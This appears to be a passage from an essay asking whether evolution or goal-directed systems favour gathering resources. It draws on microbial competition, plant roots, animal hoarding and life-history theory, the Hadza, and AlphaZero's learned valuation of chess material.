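Tilman's rule compares existing species, but selection can also lower the resource requirement within a species. Studies of algae and plants have found this after generations of competition. Adapting to scarcity can also slow growth when the resource is plentiful. In one experiment, yeast evolved for many generations in a chemostat short of glucose. When given plenty of glucose, the evolved yeast grew at a rate of 0.28 per hour, compared with 0.37 for its ancestor.

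Ju and DeAngelis point out in *The R\*, rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem* (2008) that nearly all the support for the rule comes from microbes. *Resource use patterns predict long-term outcomes of plant competition* (2007) provides some evidence from larger organisms. In its eleven-year experiment with prairie plants, the species that could live on less soil nitrate and less light usually displaced its competitor. The ecologists sowed the plants densely in uniform soil, watered them regularly and kept disturbance to a minimum. Few of the pairs coexisted under these conditions, but many species live together in a real prairie, so other processes must help the losers survive there.

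Ju and DeAngelis used a computer model of trees that divide their energy between leaves, roots and wood. The trees that put the most energy into their roots drew nutrients down to the lowest level. A different division captured the most energy overall, and the trees that won used neither strategy. This is only a model, but the result is plausible. Trees compete for light as well as nutrients, so being the best at living on few nutrients isn't enough, because a tree that puts everything into its roots will end up in its neighbours' shade.

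### Fast, wasteful eaters

The formula for $R^*$ includes how fast a species grows but not how many offspring it produces from a given amount of food. In a chemostat, the amount of nutrient that goes into each cell affects how many cells the vessel can hold but not which species wins. Even a very wasteful species can therefore displace a more efficient one.

Organisms that live on food made by others often face a trade-off between speed and efficiency in breaking it down. A cell breaks down sugar and stores some of the energy in a molecule called ATP, which powers its other work. The rest of the energy drives the reaction, which can run quickly if the cell stores only a little but would stop if the cell stored it all. Yeast can ferment sugar quickly for about 2 molecules of ATP per molecule of glucose, or respire it more slowly for many times that number.

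Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001), in *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways*, argued that this creates a dilemma for cells that share their food. Suppose a fast cell uses 10 units of sugar an hour and gets 2 units of ATP from each, while a thrifty cell uses 1 unit of sugar an hour and gets 15 units of ATP from it. The fast cell then makes 20 units of ATP an hour and the thrifty cell 15. Suppose the population is very large and starts with 100 units of sugar per cell.

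| Situation | ATP for a fast cell | ATP for a thrifty cell |
|---|---|---|
| Shared sugar, nearly all cells thrifty | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Shared sugar, nearly all cells fast | 200 | 150 |
| Each cell has its own sugar | 200 | 1,500 |

When nearly all the cells are thrifty, the sugar lasts 100 hours. A fast cell in this population uses 1,000 units of sugar, ten times its share, and leaves more descendants than a thrifty cell. Its descendants spread until nearly all the cells are fast, and the sugar then lasts only ten hours. Every cell is much worse off than before, but a thrifty cell would do even worse, because other cells would eat the sugar it saved.

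The thrifty cell wins easily if it has its own supply of sugar. Cells don't have private supplies, but many live packed together, mostly among close relatives, so the sugar a thrifty cell leaves feeds copies of itself. Pfeiffer and colleagues conclude that thrift can be a form of cooperation and may evolve in environments with this kind of spatial structure. This doesn't require the cells to recognise one another or remember anything.

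Craig MacLean and Ivana Gudelj tested the idea in 2006 with two strains of yeast that differed genetically only in how they used glucose. The "cheater" used it quickly and wastefully, and the "cooperator" used it slowly and efficiently. Either one strain displaced the other or both persisted, depending on how the food supply varied in space and time. MacLean and Gudelj attributed both outcomes to substances that form inside the cell as it breaks down sugar and affect how efficiently it turns food into offspring. So the wasteful strain doesn't always take over when food is shared.

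A population can even do better with a mix of cooperators and cheats than with cooperators alone. In *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) studied yeast in which cooperators release an enzyme that breaks down table sugar into forms that any nearby cell can absorb, while cheats absorb these sugars without making the enzyme. The yeast populations did best when the two types coexisted. One reason is that yeast uses sugar inefficiently when sugar is plentiful, so a population of only cooperators releases more than it can use well.

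One organism's waste can also become food for others. *Clonal Reinforcement Drives Evolution of a Simple Microbial Community* describes a population of *E. coli* that started from a single cell line and evolved into three types while living on a limited supply of glucose. The most common type was the best at finding scarce glucose, because of mutations that increased its uptake but also favoured fermentation over respiration. It therefore excreted partly used food, which the other two types ate. This type had a low requirement in Tilman's sense but used food wastefully, so being able to live on scarce food is different from using food efficiently.

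According to *Power and Efficiency in Living Systems*, speed and efficiency often conflict when an organism is acquiring resources but often rise together when it is using them to grow or reproduce. Suppose an animal needs 1 unit of energy an hour to stay alive and 10 units to produce an offspring. If it takes ten hours to produce one, it uses 20 units in total, but if it takes two hours, it uses only 12. A faster animal uses less of its food to stay alive while producing each offspring, so selection for efficiency could favour faster animals.

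### Roots in shared soil

Plants that share soil face a similar dilemma. When a plant grows alone, a new root mostly takes up nutrients that the plant's other roots would have absorbed anyway. When a plant shares soil with a neighbour, some of those nutrients would have gone to the neighbour, so the plant gains more from growing the root.

Gersani, Brown and colleagues modelled competition between plants as a game in *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition* (2001). They predicted that each plant would grow more root and produce less seed as more plants shared a space, even if the soil and nutrients per plant stayed the same.

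A small example shows why. Suppose that $x$ units of root per plant take up nutrients worth $20\sqrt{x}$ per plant, that each unit of root costs 1, and that plants sharing soil get nutrients in proportion to their roots. A plant on its own does best with 100 units of root, which bring in 200 and cost 100. It has 100 left for seeds, and another root would gain it nothing. If two such plants share twice the soil, the first to add a root gains about 0.5, nearly all of it at the other's expense. The other has the same reason to add roots, and neither has a reason to stop until both have 225. Their roots then bring in 300 each and cost 225, which leaves only 75 for seeds. With $n$ plants sharing, each ends up with

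$$x = \left(20 - \frac{10}{n}\right)^2$$

units of root. As $n$ grows, this approaches 400 and the amount left for seeds approaches zero.

Gersani and colleagues tested the prediction in a greenhouse by growing some soybean plants alone and others in pairs that shared twice the space. The plants that shared grew more root and produced less seed. O'Brien (2009), in *Tragedy of the Commons in the Field*, explains that once every plant grows extra roots, none of them benefits from the roots, but all of them still use resources to grow them. Hanson's colonists are in the same position when they race for the next oasis.

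An important flaw in the experiment is that a plant with its own space had half as much soil to grow into as a plant that shared, even though the amount of soil per plant was the same. Semchenko, Hutchings and John (2007) objected in *Challenging the tragedy of the commons in root competition* that such experiments change the volume of soil as well as the presence of a neighbour, so either could explain the difference in roots.

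*Challenging the tragedy of the commons in root competition* offers two other explanations for the earlier results. Plants in small spaces may inhibit their own roots, and plants that share a larger space may place their roots inefficiently. The paper reports some evidence for the first. Roots release chemicals that can slow the growth of other roots, including the plant's own, and these may build up in a small pot. These chemicals were the reason that dividing the pot reduced root growth. When the soil contained activated carbon, which absorbs such chemicals, plants in divided pots did better than plants with a competitor.

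Murphy and Dudley also studied soybeans and found that plants with root neighbours grew more but didn't devote less to reproduction, although Gersani's model predicts that they would. They concluded that soybeans can detect a neighbour's roots and respond to them.

The model's logic is sound for any plant whose extra roots take nutrients from its neighbours. It is much less certain that soybeans behave this way, and other species may respond differently. If some species do compete this way, they will be a clear case of selection favouring organisms that take more at one another's expense, even though they gain nothing overall.

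### Does the winner use the most energy?

Lotka's principle holds that selection tends to increase the total flow of energy through living things. In 2008, the ecologist John DeLong tested it on published laboratory experiments in which two species had competed. If Lotka was right, each competition should have ended in whichever outcome had the greatest flow of energy, whether one species survived or both. DeLong reported that the principle predicted the outcomes.

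This supports Lotka's principle, but it doesn't show that selection favours the individuals that take most. In the chemostat example, the slow species won because it could live on less food, and its population also consumed more than the fast species would have. Lotka's principle and Tilman's rule therefore predict the same winner, and we can't tell from this kind of experiment which one explains the result.

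When the food is alive, competition can favour organisms that end up getting less energy from it. Suppose that two kinds of grazer eat grass that regrows at a rate of $R(1-R)$, where $R$ is the fraction of the ground it covers. One kind needs 25% cover to maintain its numbers and the other needs 10%. If the grass settles at a steady level, the second kind displaces the first by eating the grass down to 10% cover. The grass regrows at 0.1875 at 25% cover but at only 0.09 at 10% cover, so the winners get less than half as much food as the losers would have got on their own.

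The grass might never reach a steady level. In a standard model of consumers and living food, the two populations can either settle or keep rising and falling. *Linking power, efficiency, and bifurcations in consumer–resource systems*, a 2025 preprint, proves that the consumer's power output is greatest exactly at the boundary between the two behaviours, so a population that selection had pushed to maximum power would be on the edge of instability.

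Gianinetti (2026), in *A Reappraisal of the Principle of Maximum Power*, defends a modified version of Lotka's principle. He thinks the simplest version is a truism, since the microbe that grows fastest on a dish of food will obviously get ahead at first. Once the dish is full, the principle holds only if the fastest grower is also the best competitor, which he says is usually not the case. He argues that organisms that gather energy quickly prevail for a while, but those that gather it stably dominate in the long run. Trees, for example, put a lot of energy into wood and take years to get it back.

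That seems true of forests. But Gianinetti also redefines the principle so that the winner is whatever uses energy fastest while outcompeting its rivals and coping with the organisms that eat it. This definition includes winning, so it can't be used to predict the winner. He acknowledges that comparing all the alternatives in advance is often impossible.

A more direct approach is to let organisms compete for many generations and measure how they change. *Evolution Under Competition Increases Population Production* (Briddon, Estevens and Ghedini, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with four species of marine algae. The researchers kept the algae in bags that let nutrients through but not cells, so that species could compete without mixing. Some beakers held four bags of the same species and others held one bag of each. The researchers moved some of the algae into fresh seawater once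 a week for four and a half months, or about 120 generations.

The smallest species declined and had to be left out of the analysis. Between the ninth and seventeenth weeks, the other three evolved to produce a greater total volume of cells, through either larger populations or larger cells. Their cells also kept up a higher net production of energy under crowded conditions than they had before. It made no difference whether their competitors belonged to the same species.

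These results fit the idea that crowding favours populations that capture more energy. But every population was crowded by the end of each week, so there was no uncrowded group to compare them with to test whether competition was the cause. The fresh seawater also gave the algae a few days of plenty every week, which would have favoured fast growth as well as the ability to live on little.

Competitors in the wild can keep each other away from food as well as eat it. In *Metabolic rate, context‐dependent selection, and the competition‐colonization trade‐off*, Pettersen, Hall and colleagues (2020) measured selection on a small marine invertebrate in the field. Individuals that used energy faster did better where they faced competition from other species than where they didn't, and the two environments could be a few centimetres apart. *Metabolic phenotype mediates the outcome of competitive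 interactions* notes that animals with high metabolic rates are often more active, bolder and more aggressive in defending territory. Although their greater need for food should be a disadvantage when food is scarce, they may get more of what there is. These findings support Vermeij's claim that competition favours power, at least where organisms can use that power to exclude their rivals, which Tilman's bacteria cannot do.

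### Lineages that need very little

Many successful organisms respond to scarcity by using almost nothing. Some bacteria form spores, which have a tough coat and hardly any metabolism, and others shut down most of their activity. A large share of the microbes in ordinary soil is dormant at any given time.

Suppose a population goes 60 days without food. If active cells die at 10% a day, fewer than 0.2% of them will survive. If dormant cells die at 0.1% a day, about 94% will survive. When food returned, the active cells would have to double nine more times than the dormant ones to catch up. Dormant cells lose some time waking up, but rarely enough for their rivals to double nine times.

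Microbes can wait much longer than 60 days. In 2020, Yuki Morono and colleagues reported that they had revived microbes collected from sediment layers up to 101.5 million years old beneath the South Pacific, in a region where very little food reaches the seabed. Once fed, the cells grew and divided. It isn't clear whether they had been completely dormant or living extremely slowly, but either way their lineages had lasted on a minute supply of energy.

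Taking more isn't the only way to get through a shortage, as dormancy shows, and it is impossible for a cell with nothing to take. Resources still affect selection, because a spore's descendants must eat later, and a lineage that never woke up would leave no descendants.

Other lineages have lost many of their ancestors' genes and abilities. *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium that parasitises people, has around 480 protein-coding genes, compared with about 4,300 in *E. coli*. It has no cell wall, and it gets amino acids from its host because it can't make them. At first sight, this lineage seems to have prospered by needing less.

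Parasites are weaker evidence for this than they seem. *Mycoplasma* has less to build and copy, but it needs amino acids as much as any other bacterium and relies on other organisms to make them. It may also have lost genes without gaining any advantage. Once a host supplies a nutrient, a mutation that destroys the gene for making it does no harm, and in small populations even slightly harmful gene losses can spread by chance.

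A better example is *Pelagibacter ubique*, a bacterium of the open ocean. It has no host and has to find all its own food, yet in 2005 Stephen Giovannoni and colleagues counted only 1,354 protein-coding genes in its genome, with hardly any spare DNA between them. It belongs to a group of bacteria that makes up around a quarter of all microbial cells in the sea. Chance probably doesn't explain its small genome, because selection can act on very small advantages in populations this large. Copying DNA uses nitrogen and phosphorus, which are both scarce in much of the ocean, so a cell with less DNA needs less of these nutrients to divide. Bacteria with larger genomes can grow much faster when they find a rich patch of food, but such patches are rare in most of the ocean.

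### More, faster or less

Selection favours needing less when a resource is scarce, arrives steadily, and is open to everyone. It favours taking faster when food comes in large bursts, when many of the population die young, or when strangers will eat whatever an organism leaves. It favours taking more than others when an organism can keep them away from what it has taken, as a tree does with light and a territorial animal does with food. So selection can produce resource-seeking without goals, as the second view holds, but the lineage that takes the most won't always win.

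Many environments alternate between plenty and scarcity, and an organism that could adjust its behaviour to each would benefit in both. In a 2006 press statement reproduced by Straddle3, the yeast researchers suggested that the ideal type would switch between selfish and efficient metabolism, and MacLean pointed out that microbes can do this in response to simple cues, without rational thought.

Giulia Ghedini and Dustin Marshall later saw something like this evolve in marine algae. According to The Microbiologist, algae that evolved alongside competitors became smaller and more flexible than algae that evolved alone. They used resources faster when resources were abundant and slowed their metabolism when they were scarce, so they could sustain larger populations without growing more slowly. A later experiment by Ghedini and Briddon found no such difference between algae that competed with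 other species and algae that competed only with their own, so the effect may depend on the species or on how crowded the algae were to begin with.

Even these flexible algae don't build up a private stock like a squirrel's. Such a stock benefits an organism only if it can keep what it gathers. Bacteria in a well-mixed vessel can't keep food outside their cells, because their neighbours can eat whatever they leave. A squirrel can bury its nuts, but it benefits only if it lives long enough to dig them up.

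## How lifespan and danger set the amount worth storing

A squirrel that buries a nut, a young tree that puts its energy into wood, and a firm that builds a factory all accept less now for a chance of more later. Whether any of them gains depends on how long it survives.

Suppose a system produces 1 unit per period towards its goal. It could instead produce nothing for 10 periods while it builds capacity, and then produce 2 units per period. Over $T$ periods it produces $T$ units without building and $2(T-10)$ with building, so building produces more only if $T$ is more than 20.

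| Periods available | Output without building | Output with building |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 180 |

A system with 15 periods left and one with 100 could have the same goal, but only the second has a reason to build.

### When the end is uncertain

Few systems know when they will end. Suppose the system survives each period with probability $s$, however old it is. It lives to finish building with probability $s^{10}$. If it does, its prospects are the same as they were at the start, except that it now produces twice as much. Building therefore pays if

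$$2s^{10} > 1,$$

which means that $s$ must be above $2^{-1/10}$, or about 93.3%. The average life is $1/(1-s)$, so a system with this survival rate lasts about 15 periods.

A system that lasted exactly 15 periods would lose by building, but an average of 15 includes some very long lives. With a 93.3% chance of surviving each period, half of the systems that start building die before they finish. Each of these loses at most 10 units, while a system that lasts 100 periods gains 80.

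Discounting leads to the same formula. Suppose an immortal system multiplies the value of output by $\delta$ for each period it has to wait. It should build if $2\delta^{10} > 1$. A system that discounts and is also in danger should build if

$$2(s\delta)^{10} > 1.$$

Only the product of the survival rate and the discount factor matters. A system with a survival rate of 0.96 and no discounting should build, and so should a safe system with a discount factor of 0.97. A system with that survival rate and that discount factor should not, because the left side of the condition is then about 0.98. Turner and colleagues' results about keeping options open are easiest to prove for agents that barely discount, so they should apply less to agents in constant danger.

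Danger and discounting still differ, because a patient system in danger has a reason to gather whatever would make it safer, such as walls or medicine, while an impatient system that is already safe does not. Danger also matters only if the system's goal requires it to survive. People save for grandchildren who will outlive them, and a machine whose goal is to have the digits of pi calculated, by itself or by anything else, can build computers that keep calculating after it is destroyed. In such cases, the system's own lifespan is the wrong number to use in the formula.

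### When to stop building

Once the system has doubled its output, it could build again. Suppose each round of building takes 10 periods and adds 1 unit of output per period. The first round doubles output, the second raises it by half, and the third by a third, but the chance of dying during each round stays the same. A system that produces $c$ units per period should build again only if $(c+1)s^{10} > c$.

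| Survival per period | Average life in periods | Output at which it should stop building |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 14 | 1 |
| 95% | 20 | 2 |
| 97% | 33 | 3 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 100 |

Longer-lived systems should build much more, but each should eventually stop and use what it has. If a system faced no danger and didn't discount the future, another round of building would always look worthwhile, so it would build forever without producing anything.

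### Growing before breeding

Animals face a similar choice, which biologists study in life-history theory. A fish can breed as soon as it is able, or grow first and have more young later. If predators or other outside causes kill many adults, the theory generally predicts that selection will favour breeding early.

The best-known test is an 11-year experiment on guppies in Trinidad, which David Reznick, Heather Bryga and John Endler published in 1990. Reznick discusses it with Sridhar in *Revisiting Reznick et al. 1990* (2017). The biologists moved guppies from a stretch of river where large fish ate many of the adults to one where the only predator was a small fish that ate mainly the young. After 30 to 60 generations, males from the transplanted population matured at about 58 days, compared with about 48 days in the original population. Females also first gave birth later and at a larger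 size. The biologists had raised fish from both populations in the same laboratory conditions, so the differences were inherited. Reznick, Shaw and colleagues later used transplants in two streams to study how predators select for these traits.

Guppies whose adults were safer evolved to spend longer growing, which is the equivalent of building in the investment example. The transplant changed which fish died as well as how many, so it doesn't isolate the effect of danger in general, but it does show that selection can adjust how long an animal spends growing.

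*Genetic and Pharmacological Factors That Influence Reproductive Aging in Nematodes* reports that guppies from dangerous waters bred earlier in the laboratory and had more young, but also lived longer. This did not fit the biologist George Williams's 1957 prediction that high adult mortality would lead to faster ageing. He reasoned that selection does little for the health of old animals if hardly any animals get old. One possible reason for the guppies' longer lives, which *Effects of Extrinsic Mortality on the Evolution of Aging* discusses, is that predators thin out the population and leave more food for each survivor.

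There is a more general reason why danger doesn't always shorten an evolved creature's investments. Selection compares a lineage with the rest of the population. In a growing population, an offspring born later makes up a smaller share of the total than one born now. If the population multiplies by $\lambda$ each period, the prospect of an offspring $t$ periods from now counts for

$$\left(\frac{s}{\lambda}\right)^t.$$

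A new danger that kills animals at the same rate at every age lowers $s$ and $\lambda$ in the same proportion, so if nothing else changes, selection favours the same timing as before.

But a population can't shrink forever. As it thins out, either survival or reproduction has to improve, and the effect on selection depends on which one does. Suppose the population is stable and each fish survives a period with probability 0.96, until a new predator lowers this to 0.90. If fewer fish then starve, survival may climb back to 0.96, and selection still favours growing for 10 periods to double later output. If the survivors have more young instead, survival stays at 0.90. Selection then favours breeding at once, because $2 \times 0.90^{10}$ is about 0.70, which is less than 1.

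*Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories* finds the same dependence for ageing. In its models, danger speeds up ageing if crowding reduces fertility, makes no difference if crowding reduces survival equally at all ages, and delays ageing if crowding is hardest on the old. *Extrinsic mortality can shape life-history traits, including senescence* (2018) defends Williams, arguing that the classic calculations against him apply only to a narrow range of ecological conditions. Both papers imply that an evolved animal's death rate alone isn't enough to predict how long it will invest.

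If a planner's goal is simply to calculate digits of pi, its share of the world's digits doesn't matter, so its formula has no $\lambda$. For that planner, the risk of dying before the building is finished always makes building less worthwhile.

### Stores that others can steal

A squirrel needs stored food for as long as it lives. Many animals hide food in hundreds or thousands of places that they can't defend. In *Reciprocal pilferage and the evolution of food-hoarding behavior*, Vander Wall and Jenkins (2003) surveyed the literature and found that thieves often take 2–30% of this food per day. Half of it would be gone after about 34 days at the lowest rate and about two days at the highest.

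*The history of scatter hoarding studies* (2010) traces modern research on hoarding to a 1978 paper in which Malte Andersson and John Krebs used game theory to ask how the behavior could evolve. Suppose one bird in a group of five stores food worth 10 and loses 1 by storing it. If all five birds are equally good at finding the food, each gets 2, but the hoarder is left with only 1, so the birds that don't hoard do better. Now suppose the hoarder is four times as likely as any other bird to find each item, perhaps because it remembers where it put them. It gets 5 and is left with 4, while the others get 1.25 each. Andersson and Krebs concluded that hoarding can evolve only if hoarders have enough of an advantage in recovering their own stores.

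Later models loosened this condition. Smulders (1998), in *A game theoretical model of the evolution of food hoarding*, found that hoarding could spread even if owners had no special means of recovering their food, provided winters were severe enough. Vander Wall and Jenkins argue that animals can tolerate theft because the thieves hoard too, so victims can steal from them later. An animal that only stole would still avoid the effort of hoarding, so their argument seems safest where owners have at least a small advantage in recovering their own stores. Zwolak, Clement and colleagues (2021), in *Mast seeding promotes evolution of scatter-hoarding*, report that most studies of rodents find such an advantage, with owners two to four times as likely to recover their stores.

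Zwolak and colleagues modelled mice that live on beech seeds, using data mostly from yellow-necked mice. About 77.5% of the mice survive each month, so only 36% survive a four-month season. Without theft, storing a seed makes sense only if it is worth almost 2.8 times as much in winter as in autumn. If thieves take a quarter of the store, it has to be worth about 3.7 times as much.

That can happen because beeches produce most of their seeds in occasional bumper years. A mouse can use only so much food for breeding at one time. With the values in the model, a mouse that has eaten 1,000 seeds gains about a ninth as much from one more as a mouse that has eaten 100. Many mice also starve in the lean years, so there are fewer mice left to steal stored seeds when the next big crop falls. Zwolak and colleagues found that both effects favour storing.

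Their model also shows that longer-lived animals don't always store more, because the effect of better survival depends on the season. Better survival in autumn favours storing, because more of the mice that hide seeds live to eat them. Better survival in winter or summer makes storing less worthwhile, partly because the population grows and includes more thieves. It matters whether an animal survives until it can use its store, but living longer after that may not make storing more worthwhile.

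Even where hoarding pays, more isn't always better. In a model of birds that store food for the winter, Brodin, Lundborg and Clark (2001), in *The Effect of Dominance on Food Hoarding*, assume that a bird's chance of surviving rises with the food it eats but falls with the effort and danger of storing it. If $h$ is the amount stored, $h_0$ the food available without storing and $k$ the cost of storing, fitness is proportional to

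$$(h + h_0)e^{-kh},$$

which is greatest when

$$h^* = \frac{1}{k} - h_0.$$

Suppose $k$ is 0.001 and $h_0$ is 400. The bird should store 600 items, and storing a 601st would lower its chance of surviving. If a harsher winter cuts $h_0$ to 100, it should store 900. If $h_0$ is 1,000 or more, it should store nothing.

This formula is for a low-ranking bird that is no better than others at finding its own stores. A dominant bird can steal from it, but takes the same fraction of its stored food as of everything else, so theft doesn't change the best amount to store. The dominant bird should store less, since it can eat some of its neighbour's food. Brodin and colleagues found that it should often store nothing unless owners have an advantage in recovering what they hide. They knew of no species in which high-ranking birds don't hoard, which suggests that owners usually have this advantage.

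Field evidence that hoarding helps is harder to interpret. *Fitness consequences of hoarding behaviour in the Eurasian red squirrel* reports that squirrels that recovered many stored seeds gained weight and were more likely to survive the spring breeding season. But healthy squirrels may be better at both digging up seeds and staying alive.

### The cost of carrying fat

Many small birds store much of their energy as body fat. Thieves can't take it, but a heavier bird turns and climbs more slowly when a hawk attacks, which limits how much fat is worth carrying. As an invented example, suppose a bird with $f$ grams of fat has a $4\%/f$ chance of starving over the winter. Its chance of being caught is $4\% \times f$ if hawks are common and $1\% \times f$ if they are rare.

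| Fat carried | Total risk, hawks common | Total risk, hawks rare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 g | 10% | 8.5% |
| 1 g | 8% | 5% |
| 2 g | 10% | 4% |
| 3 g | 13.3% | 4.3% |

The bird should carry 1 gram when hawks are common and 2 grams when they are rare. It shouldn't carry 3 grams in either case, even if it could find the food.

Pesticides made sparrowhawks scarce in Britain in the 1960s, and the hawks recovered after the pesticides were regulated. In *Predation risk and the cost of being fat* (1995), Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins compared these changes with the weights of British great tits since 1950. The tits became lighter in particular regions as hawks returned there, which makes a nationwide cause less likely. Individual birds had also adjusted their weight, so the change wasn't due to hawks eating the heavy ones. Great tits seem to have inherited a way of adjusting their reserves to the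 danger around them, presumably without calculating their risk of death.

A much larger study found a weaker link. Furness and Robinson (2018), in *Long‐term declines in winter body mass of tits throughout Britain and Ireland*, analysed more than 900,000 captures of blue, coal and great tits from 1965 to 2017. Birds were lighter in winters with more sparrowhawks, but a typical change in temperature had more than twenty times the effect of a typical change in sparrowhawk numbers. The birds also kept getting lighter after sparrowhawk numbers levelled off in the 1990s, possibly because people were putting out more food.

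This weakens the case for hawks as the main cause of the long decline, though it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Furness and Robinson used a single index of hawk numbers for all of England, starting in 1974, so they couldn't use the regional differences that made the earlier study persuasive. They also found that the link with hawks was stronger in warmer winters. That fits the trade-off, since being light is less risky for a bird when starvation is less likely.

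Experiments also give mixed results. In *Diurnal mass gain strategies and perceived predation risk*, researchers showed model sparrowhawks to wild great tits and weighed the birds through the day. The birds gained weight later in the day, so they were lighter while hawks could hunt them. In *Individual response in body mass and basal metabolism*, Broggi and Nilsson (2023) frightened captive great tits for several days with stuffed predators, alarm calls and other threats, but the birds' weight didn't change. Broggi and Nilsson suggest that different predators may call for opposite responses, which could have cancelled each other out.

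For five or six days, Broggi and Nilsson halved the same birds' food, cut it to a quarter at the end, and took the tray away at unpredictable times. The birds lowered their resting metabolism by about 7% instead of getting fatter, a response the usual theory leaves out. If a bird's total energy use fell by that much, the same amount of fat would last about 7.5% longer. The real saving on a cold night would be smaller, because the bird has to spend a lot of energy keeping warm.

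Brodin (2000), in *Why do hoarding birds gain fat in winter in the wrong way*, argues that hoarding birds can get by with less body fat because they also store food outside their bodies and can fetch it late in the afternoon. So a bird with little fat may still have plenty of food for the night stored in the bark of nearby trees.

Using less can be as good a way to prepare for a long future as gathering more. Suppose a system produces 1 unit per period and has a 95% chance of surviving each period. On average, it would last about 20 periods and produce about 20 units. If running at half speed slowed its use of resources and raised its chance of surviving each period to 98%, it would last about 50 periods and produce about 25 units.

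Many long-lived animals use energy slowly for their size. Gram for gram, a mouse uses energy roughly twenty times as fast as an elephant, and it rarely lives more than two or three years. The pattern has plenty of exceptions, since birds use energy faster than mammals of the same size and usually live longer. An elephant also eats far more in total than a mouse. A long life therefore gives a system a reason to keep reserves and maintain what it has, but whether it should also take in more depends on how that would affect its chances of surviving.

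### People who store little

The anthropologist James Woodburn, who lived among the Hadza of Tanzania, described societies where a drive to accumulate is hard to see. If such a drive were inborn and worked like hunger, one would expect to find it in every society. ASA's *James Woodburn (1934–2022)*, an obituary from an association of social anthropologists, calls his 1982 paper *Egalitarian Societies* his most influential. *Egalitarian Societies* distinguishes "immediate-return" societies, where people soon eat most of what they get, from "delayed-return" societies, where people own things that pay off later, such as boats, fish traps, beehives or stored food. Farmers, herders and many foragers live in delayed-return societies.

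According to P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies*, people in immediate-return societies value consumption over accumulation and share food with everyone present on the day they get it. Woodburn, whom P2P Foundation quotes, wrote that these societies "systematically eliminate distinctions" of wealth, power and status, except those between men and women. Hadza men spend a lot of time gambling for arrows and other belongings, which keeps goods circulating.

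Many Hadza who reach adulthood live into their sixties or beyond, so short lives don't explain why they store little food. Storing brings them little benefit because meat rots quickly in the heat, people have to carry whatever they keep when the camp moves several times a year, and neighbours expect a share of any surplus. A hunter who gives away most of a large animal can expect meat from others when his own hunting fails, so sharing the meat may preserve its value better than drying it.

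Woodburn's evidence therefore counts against a drive so strong that people accumulate whatever the circumstances, but it doesn't show that they have no inclination to accumulate. If a society has to work at keeping its members equal, some of them probably want more than their share. The Hadza show that social pressure can contain that wish for generations.

A 2014 study by the anthropologist Coren Apicella and colleagues suggests that even attachment to possessions varies with circumstances. People in many countries are reluctant to trade something they have just received for something equally good. Hadza who had more contact with markets and tourists shared this reluctance, but those in remote camps did not. The two groups share an evolutionary history, so the difference probably comes from how they live, though people who chose to live near tourists may already have been different.

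*The Evolution of Equality* (2024) places Woodburn's paper in a tradition that treats equality as the universal result of foraging, and criticises the assumption that equality must have been innate in our early ancestors because it is common among modern foragers. Foragers on the Northwest Coast of North America stored large amounts of salmon, ranked families by wealth and status, and kept slaves. The objection about universality seems a little unfair to Woodburn, since his distinction was meant to separate foragers like these from the Hadza. But it is a strong objection to treating the Hadza as a picture of human nature before farming.

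A stronger criticism came in the 1980s, when the anthropologist Edwin Wilmsen and others argued that some of the best-known foragers of southern Africa had traded with herders and worked for them for centuries, and that they owned little because more powerful people had pushed them to the margins. Woodburn did not accept that domination by outsiders explained immediate-return societies in general. Where Wilmsen's account is right, though, these foragers are in much the same position as a mouse whose neighbours steal its food. A family that expects its neighbours to take whatever it saves has little reason to save, even if it wants to own more.

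## Do artificial systems with no evolutionary history gather resources?

Squirrels, guppies and people all evolved, so their behaviour can't show whether having a goal is enough to make a system gather resources. A machine that learns from scratch is a better test. If the first view is right, a system rewarded only for something other than gathering resources should still learn to value the resources that help it earn that reward. If the third view is right, and Zador and LeCun's argument about dominance extends to resources, it shouldn't do so unless someone built the tendency in.

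### Chess without human games

The cleanest case is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself. It started with the rules and a neural network with random settings, it never saw a human game, and its only reward was the result of each game. For any position, the network estimates who will win and which moves are worth considering, and a search then looks ahead. Training adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search favoured and the result of the game.

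McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied copies of the network saved during a million training steps. To measure how much the network valued each kind of piece, they took about 100,000 positions from human games and fitted a formula that predicts its estimate from the piece counts alone:

$$\hat v = \tanh(w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q + b).$$

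The prediction $\hat v$ runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. $d_P$ is how many more pawns the player has than the opponent, and the other $d$s are the same difference for knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The weights $w$ are how much each piece matters, and $b$ is a constant. After about 128,000 steps, the weights were close to the values beginners learn from chess books, roughly 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

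McGrath and colleagues also fitted a version with broader features of the position. Material, meaning the pieces a player has, mattered first, from about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and piece mobility became important only after 32,000 steps or more.

Before he saw any of these measurements, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared different copies by looking at 100 games from each pairing. The copy from 16,000 steps had only a crude idea of what pieces were worth and lost games by making bad exchanges. By 32,000 steps, the program had a solid grasp of material. By 64,000 steps, it was giving up material for long-term attacks, which the earlier copy underestimated. The copy from 128,000 steps could sometimes accept such a sacrifice, defend well and win with the extra pieces.

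So AlphaZero learned to value material and then learned when to give it up, as one would expect if material were an instrumental goal. The formula also implies that extra material becomes less valuable as a player's lead grows. If a rook has a weight of 1 and $b$ is zero, being one rook ahead gives an estimate of 0.76, two rooks 0.96 and three rooks 0.995, so the third rook adds less than 0.04. Winning a single game is a satiable goal because a player can't do better than win.

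This counts against the claim that only evolved creatures, or machines deliberately made acquisitive, come to value resources. The measurements are correlations and can't show that the network's representation of material causes its moves, but Kramnik's assessment of the games agrees with them. Defenders of the third view can fairly reply that AlphaZero never tried to get anything outside the game, such as electricity or processors, but it had no way to represent them.

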